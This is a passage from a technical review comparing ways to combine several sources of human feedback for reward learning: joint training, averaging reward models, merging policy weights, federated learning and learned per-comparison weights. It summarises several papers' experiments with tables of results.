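The test kept MAVRL's assumed noise levels fixed, so joint training could not adjust for the demonstrator's wandering. A joint fit that learned a separate β for each source might have reduced the demonstrations' influence, because they conflicted with all the other feedback. That would help less with a systematic error, such as a demonstrator who always avoids the best route because a sofa blocks it. Baur and colleagues varied how noisy the feedback was but did not test consistent biases of this kind.

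### Feedback from people

None of these comparisons used human judgements. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work. Metz and colleagues encourage human studies to find realistic noise levels for each type of feedback.

Bıyık and colleagues tested joint inference on people in two user studies with a real robot arm. They compared their method with learning from a single source, with collecting the sources in a different order, and with choosing questions without regard to how hard people find them. This last approach can produce questions such as whether a car should merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which feel the same. Their method learned rewards more efficiently than these alternatives, and participants preferred it. The studies support combining demonstrations with comparisons, but they did not compare the method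 with averaging two separately trained reward models.

Real demonstrations can also be consistently wrong in one direction. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A model that treats their driving as a noisy version of what they want would learn a reward that favors driving too boldly. Comparisons between possible drives could reveal the error if the joint model allows people to drive differently from how they want to be driven.

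## Experiments with language models

People have judged far more pieces of text than robot runs, so designers of language models have plenty of human feedback to combine. But because nobody knows the true reward of an answer, experimenters check how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, or have a larger model judge the answers that the reward model selects.

There are three alternatives to joint training. A designer can train a reward model on each dataset and average the models' scores, or train a language model on each dataset and average the networks' weights, which leaves only one network to run. If users won't share their data, the designer can use federated learning, in which users' devices train copies of one model and send only the changes to a server. The server averages the changes and begins another round.

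### A comparison head and a rating head

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined comparisons of answers with ratings of each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their method, SMORM, passes a prompt and an answer through one language model, which turns them into a long list of numbers called features. Two "heads" then compute weighted sums of these features. The comparison head produces a single score s, and the attribute head produces one score per attribute. Training adjusts the language model and both heads together to minimise

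(average of −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) over the comparisons) + (average squared error of the attribute scores over the ratings)

where σ is the same function as before. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and the second amounts to assuming that the ratings contain normal noise with a fixed variance.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared this network with two separately trained models, one trained on about 80,000 comparisons and the other on ratings of answers that also appeared in those comparisons. They averaged the two models' scores for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They tried values of n up to 405, took the prompts from a different dataset to make the test harder, and used a larger reward model to score the chosen answers.

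The average of the two models picked worse answers than the comparison model alone. The jointly trained network picked better answers than either, and did about equally well with the comparison head alone and with an average of both heads. Averaging scores is therefore not harmful in itself. The separately trained attribute model was weak, and its errors influenced every choice made with the average. Zhang and colleagues mention no rescaling of the two models' scores, so a difference in scale may have added to the problem. The average did better as a reward for reinforcement learning. The judge's scores rose steadily and ended above those of two other published methods, but below those of the joint network.

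Zhang and colleagues also tested the heads separately on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Network and number of comparisons | Comparisons alone | Comparison head, joint | Ratings alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
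| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved both heads in every row. The largest gain was for Mistral with 40,000 comparisons, where the attribute head rose from 66.0 to 79.9. In the two rows with 40,000 comparisons, the ratings were human ratings of about 20,000 answers. Adding these ratings to the 40,000 comparisons helped the comparison head more than adding another 360,000 comparisons did (77.8 against 76.3 for Mistral, and 71.0 against 68.2 for Gemma). But Zhang and colleagues took the results for comparisons alone from an earlier paper, so small differences may come from details of the training.

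The balance between the two terms mattered only at the extremes. When Zhang and colleagues gave the ratings a hundredth of their usual weight, the attribute head did slightly worse than a model trained on ratings alone. When they gave the ratings ten times the usual weight, the comparison head did slightly worse than a model trained on comparisons alone.

### Shared features or pooled evidence

Whereas MAVRL fits a single reward, SMORM has two heads with separate weights, so nothing forces the heads to agree about which answer is better. The comparisons can help the attribute head only by improving the features that both heads use. The comparisons might improve these features because they contain new evidence about what people want, or because the comparison loss trains the network better even without new evidence.

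Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They made comparisons from the ratings by treating the answer with the higher combined rating as preferred. By the data processing inequality, these comparisons contain no information about people's wishes that the ratings lack. Adding them still raised the attribute head's RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 on one dataset and from 50.0 to 56.3 on another.

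These gains of 5.5 and 6.3 points required no further human judgements. With real additional comparisons, the gains in the table ranged from 4.4 to 13.9 points. Subtracting the first set of gains from the second would be misleading, because the experiment with derived comparisons used a different network, which did hardly better than guessing when trained on ratings alone. Still, a large part of SMORM's advantage could come from better features, which a designer could get without combining two sources. A cleaner test would keep the network and the number of comparisons fixed and replace the real comparisons with derived ones.

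There is also some evidence that ratings give the network information that comparisons don't. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on the comparison-only reward, its answers became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With the joint network's comparison head as the reward, all five attributes improved. The comparison-only reward model had apparently learned to favour long answers, and the ratings helped the joint network distinguish quality from length. However, the attribute scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which may have favoured the model trained with it.

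Zhang and colleagues explain the gain with a large-sample argument like the one for adding information matrices in meta-analysis. Each loss provides some information about the parameters that produce the features, so using both reduces the variance of the estimates. This assumes that the same features are right for both tasks. If training on the ratings shifts the features towards something irrelevant to the comparisons, the comparison head becomes biased, and the argument does not account for this bias.

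They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an answer's average attribute score is at least c times its comparison score minus a constant ε. This doesn't guarantee that an answer with a higher comparison score also has a higher average attribute score. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, answers with comparison scores of 4 and 2 have average attribute scores of at least 1 and 0 respectively, so the second answer could still have the higher attribute score.

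### Several models of the same data

Designers often train the same reward model several times on the same data, with a different random seed each time, and average the scores. Zhang and colleagues report that, on RewardBench, ensembles of three comparison models trained this way beat a single model by 2.8 and 1.0 points with Gemma and by 0.3 and 0.8 points with Mistral. SMORM's comparison head beat the ensembles in all four cases, although an ensemble slightly beat it on another benchmark.

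An ensemble reduces the errors that vary from one training run to the next. Suppose the error in a model's score has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from the random seed and 0.7 from the particular comparisons in the dataset. Averaging three models reduces the variance to 0.8, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.7. Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.7, because they all learned from the same comparisons.

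Averaging models trained on different sources can reduce the effect of separate errors in their data, but each model may also lack information that another one has, as in the speed and tilt example. Members of an ensemble don't have this problem because they are all trained on the same data. The success of ensembles is therefore weak evidence for averaging across sources.

### Merging trained policies

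Research on merging weights has mostly dealt with policies, meaning the language models that write the answers, and not with reward models. Many of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO policy π still implies a reward. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives

r(y) = τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant for each prompt

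Averaging the implied rewards of two policies with the same τ and reference policy would give their logarithmic pool. Averaging the networks' weights comes close to this only if the networks' outputs are nearly linear in their weights. The datasets in these experiments also tend to teach different goals, such as writing code and avoiding harm, so they aren't different evidence about one reward. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about merging reward models.

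An early comparison seemed to favour merging. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on safety and general data in six languages. They compared a model trained on a mixture with 15% safety data to a merger of two models, one trained only on safety data and the other only on general data. Of the four merging methods they tried, the best compromise came from spherical interpolation, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.

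| DPO model | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Plain weighted average of specialists | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| Spherical interpolation of specialists | 57.8% | 78.0% |

All figures are relative to the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The merged model beat the model trained on the 15% mixture on both measures, but so did the model trained only on safety data. The 15% mixture was therefore a weak baseline, and a mixture with more safety data might have done better. Aakanksha and colleagues also searched over several settings for each merging method but kept the mixture at 15% in their main comparison. In another test, they merged six models, each trained on a single language, and the result was safer and slightly better on general prompts than one model trained on all six languages.

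Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, included stronger forms of joint training. They first train a specialist on each dataset and record its loss on every example. They then train one general model on all the datasets, using only the amount by which its loss exceeds the specialist's:

max(general model's loss − specialist's loss, 0)

If the specialist's loss on an example is 0.4 and the general model's is 0.6, the excess is 0.2. Once the general model's loss falls to 0.4, the example stops influencing training. The method also gives more weight to the dataset with the largest average excess, or samples from it more often.

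Corrado and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on three combinations of datasets. The table gives the average score over several benchmarks.

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Plain pooling | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Pooling with equal sampling | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Equal average of specialists' weights | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
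| Adaptive joint training, by weight | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Adaptive joint training, by sampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Merging beat plain pooling on all three combinations, and adaptive joint training beat both. Pooling was especially bad for coding. In the first combination, the coding specialist solved 52.2% of the problems on one benchmark and the original model solved 49.9%, but the pooled model solved only 37.8%. Someone who tried only plain pooling and merging would have concluded that separate training was better.

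Most of the improvement over equal sampling seems to have come from ignoring examples that the general model had already learned as well as the specialist. With all three goals and equal sampling, ignoring them raised the average from 45.0 to 52.1. Adaptive sampling raised it only slightly more, to 53.2.

The merger's weights also affected the scores. For helpfulness and coding, giving the helpfulness specialist a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 raised the merged model's score from 39.4 to 40.4, slightly above one of the adaptive methods. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the same change lowered the score from 50.5 to 46.0, because the share of non-toxic answers fell from almost 100% to 78%. A designer therefore has to tune a merger as well as a mixture, although trying new merger weights requires no retraining.

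### A tie on 168 tasks

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, July 2026) compared the two approaches on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. One specialist model learned from easy tasks and another from tasks of medium difficulty, while a joint model learned from both sets with the same training recipe. The reward was the share of automatic tests that the model's work passed, so the experiment used no human feedback.

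| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-task specialist | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| Joint model | 16.1% | 0.539 |
| Merger by TIES | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| Merger by RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.459 |

TIES keeps the largest changes that training made to each specialist's weights. Where the specialists changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger change. RAM+ averages the changes to weights that both specialists altered and amplifies changes to weights that only one altered.

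The differences in completed tasks were not statistically significant. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merger failed, and the merger completed 13 that the joint model failed. But the test could have detected only a large difference. Significance at the usual 5% level would have required a split of at least 20 to 7 among these 27 tasks, a gap of nearly 8 percentage points over all 168. Another 63 tasks were so hard that the models failed almost all of them. McClendon also trained each model only once, and says that the result doesn't prove the methods equivalent.

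The share of tests passed is a finer measure, and the joint model scored significantly better on it than both mergers. The medium-task specialist on its own also scored significantly better than both. McClendon warns against reading too much into this, because the specialist had completed fewer tasks than the mergers and retraining might change the scores.

The specialists' weights may explain why the mergers lost some partial credit. Training had changed many of the same weights in both specialists, but in almost unrelated directions. The cosine between their changes was at most about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average of two changes at right angles contains half of each. Accordingly, the mergers' scores on individual tasks were closer to the average of the two specialists' scores than to the better one. This also helps explain why the choice of merging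 method made so little difference.

### Training without collecting the data

Merging finished models resembles one-shot averaging. Federated learning exchanges updates many times, which can bring it much closer to a joint fit.

The further each device trains between exchanges, the more federated learning behaves like an average of separate fits. Suppose two users' data depend on the same reward weight. The first user's data fit best at 0 and the second user's at 10, and the second user's data are nine times as precise, so the joint estimate is 9. If each device finds its own best value and the server takes a plain average, the result is 5. If each device instead takes one small training step from a common starting value, and the server averages the results and repeats, the process settles at 9. With 30 steps per round, it settles at about 8.9 if each step is 0.001 times the slope of the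 loss (taking the first user's curvature as 1), and at about 5.1 if each step is 0.1 times the slope.

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to human preferences. Its method, FedBis, has users' devices train a selector, which reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The selector needs less computing than a reward model. Each round, the server sends the current selector to a few users, whose devices train it for 30 steps and send it back. After 500 rounds, the selector labels pairs of answers written by a language model, and DPO trains the language model on those labels.

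Wu and colleagues divided a dataset of summary comparisons among its 53 annotators, then had an automatic judge compare the language model's summaries with human ones. A 7-billion-parameter model won 76.8% of the time before their federated training and up to 91.9% after it. A rival federated method, which ran DPO directly on the annotators' comparisons, reached only 77.0%. Part of that gap probably comes from the training data rather than from how the server combined the annotators' preferences. FedBis trained the language model on its own answers, whereas the rival method used answers from the original dataset, which may have looked quite different.

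Wu and colleagues say that differences between users make federated training converge more slowly than centralised training. Their main experiments don't include a selector trained centrally on the same comparisons, so the results don't show whether leaving the data with the users reduces accuracy, or by how much.

The experiments compared one shared selector with separate selectors for groups of users. In the version with separate selectors, FedBiscuit, each user joins the group whose selector best predicts that user's choices, but the groups must stay equal in size. The trained selectors then vote on each pair of answers. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's win rates for summaries.

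| Selector network | One shared selector | Three groups voting | Five groups voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | 89.6 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemma, 2B | 86.2 | 91.3 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

The shared selector did better with two of the three networks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators, who met from time to time to agree on their standards, so there was little need for separate selectors. They expected the groups to help more with questions and answers from Reddit, which they divided by topic among 200 simulated users. On one set of prompts, using three groups raised the larger language model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.25% to 5.63%, but lowered the smaller model's from 4.58% to 4.03%. With error margins of about 0.3 points, neither method was clearly better. Personalised reward models avoid the vote because each user can keep a separate reward.

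### Learning how much each judgement should count

Naive pooling counts every comparison equally, whether it came from an expert, a careless user or a bot. In October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, kept the single reward model but learned a separate weight w_i for each comparison. Training minimises

w₁ · loss₁ + … + w_n · loss_n

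which has the same effect as raising the likelihood of each comparison to the power w_i. It extends the idea of down-weighting a doubtful source to individual judgements.

The designer also supplies a small target set of trusted comparisons. All the weights start at 1. After some training, the method calculates how a slight change in each weight would have affected the reward model's loss on the target set, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. It repeats this over several training runs. The weights can't simply shrink to zero, because the target comparisons always count in full.

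Driss and colleagues tested this on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The target set contained comparisons about science, mathematics and coding from more careful sources. With equal weights, the reward model had a loss of 0.663 on held-out comparisons of this kind, not much better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both answers an even chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. In another test, comparisons from suspected bots made an unweighted model worse, but learned weights almost always offset this effect.

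Another experiment combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 pairs of answers labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the model trained on both datasets was no better than the model trained on the human comparisons alone, even though it had more than three times as much data. With learned weights, it did better than models trained on either dataset alone.

Giving each comparison its own weight can also correct some consistent errors that a single weight per source can't. Driss and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised regression in which a synthetic labeller is right on half of the possible cases and slightly wrong on the rest. A trusted set too small to learn from directly can still identify which synthetic examples to keep. Training on those examples eventually gives the right answer, while training on everything and then fine-tuning on the trusted set leaves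 a permanent error. The proof assumes that the designer can find the best subset of examples, which is impractical for large datasets.

With this method, choosing the target set means choosing whom to trust. If the people who labelled that set prefer long answers, the weights will favour comparisons that reward length. The method also uses trusted comparisons that could have served as training data, but a few may be enough. When Driss and colleagues used 250 trusted comparisons to set the weights and the rest for training, the model did better than when they used all of them for training, whatever the total number.

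The calculation takes a lot of computation for large models, so Driss and colleagues learned the weights with a network of half a billion parameters and reused them for networks of up to 7 billion. The larger networks also improved. A variant predicts each weight from the text of the comparison, so the designer can weight new comparisons without repeating the calculation. The main experiments compare weighting with other ways to select or reuse data for a single model, but not with averaging separate models for the human and synthetic labels.
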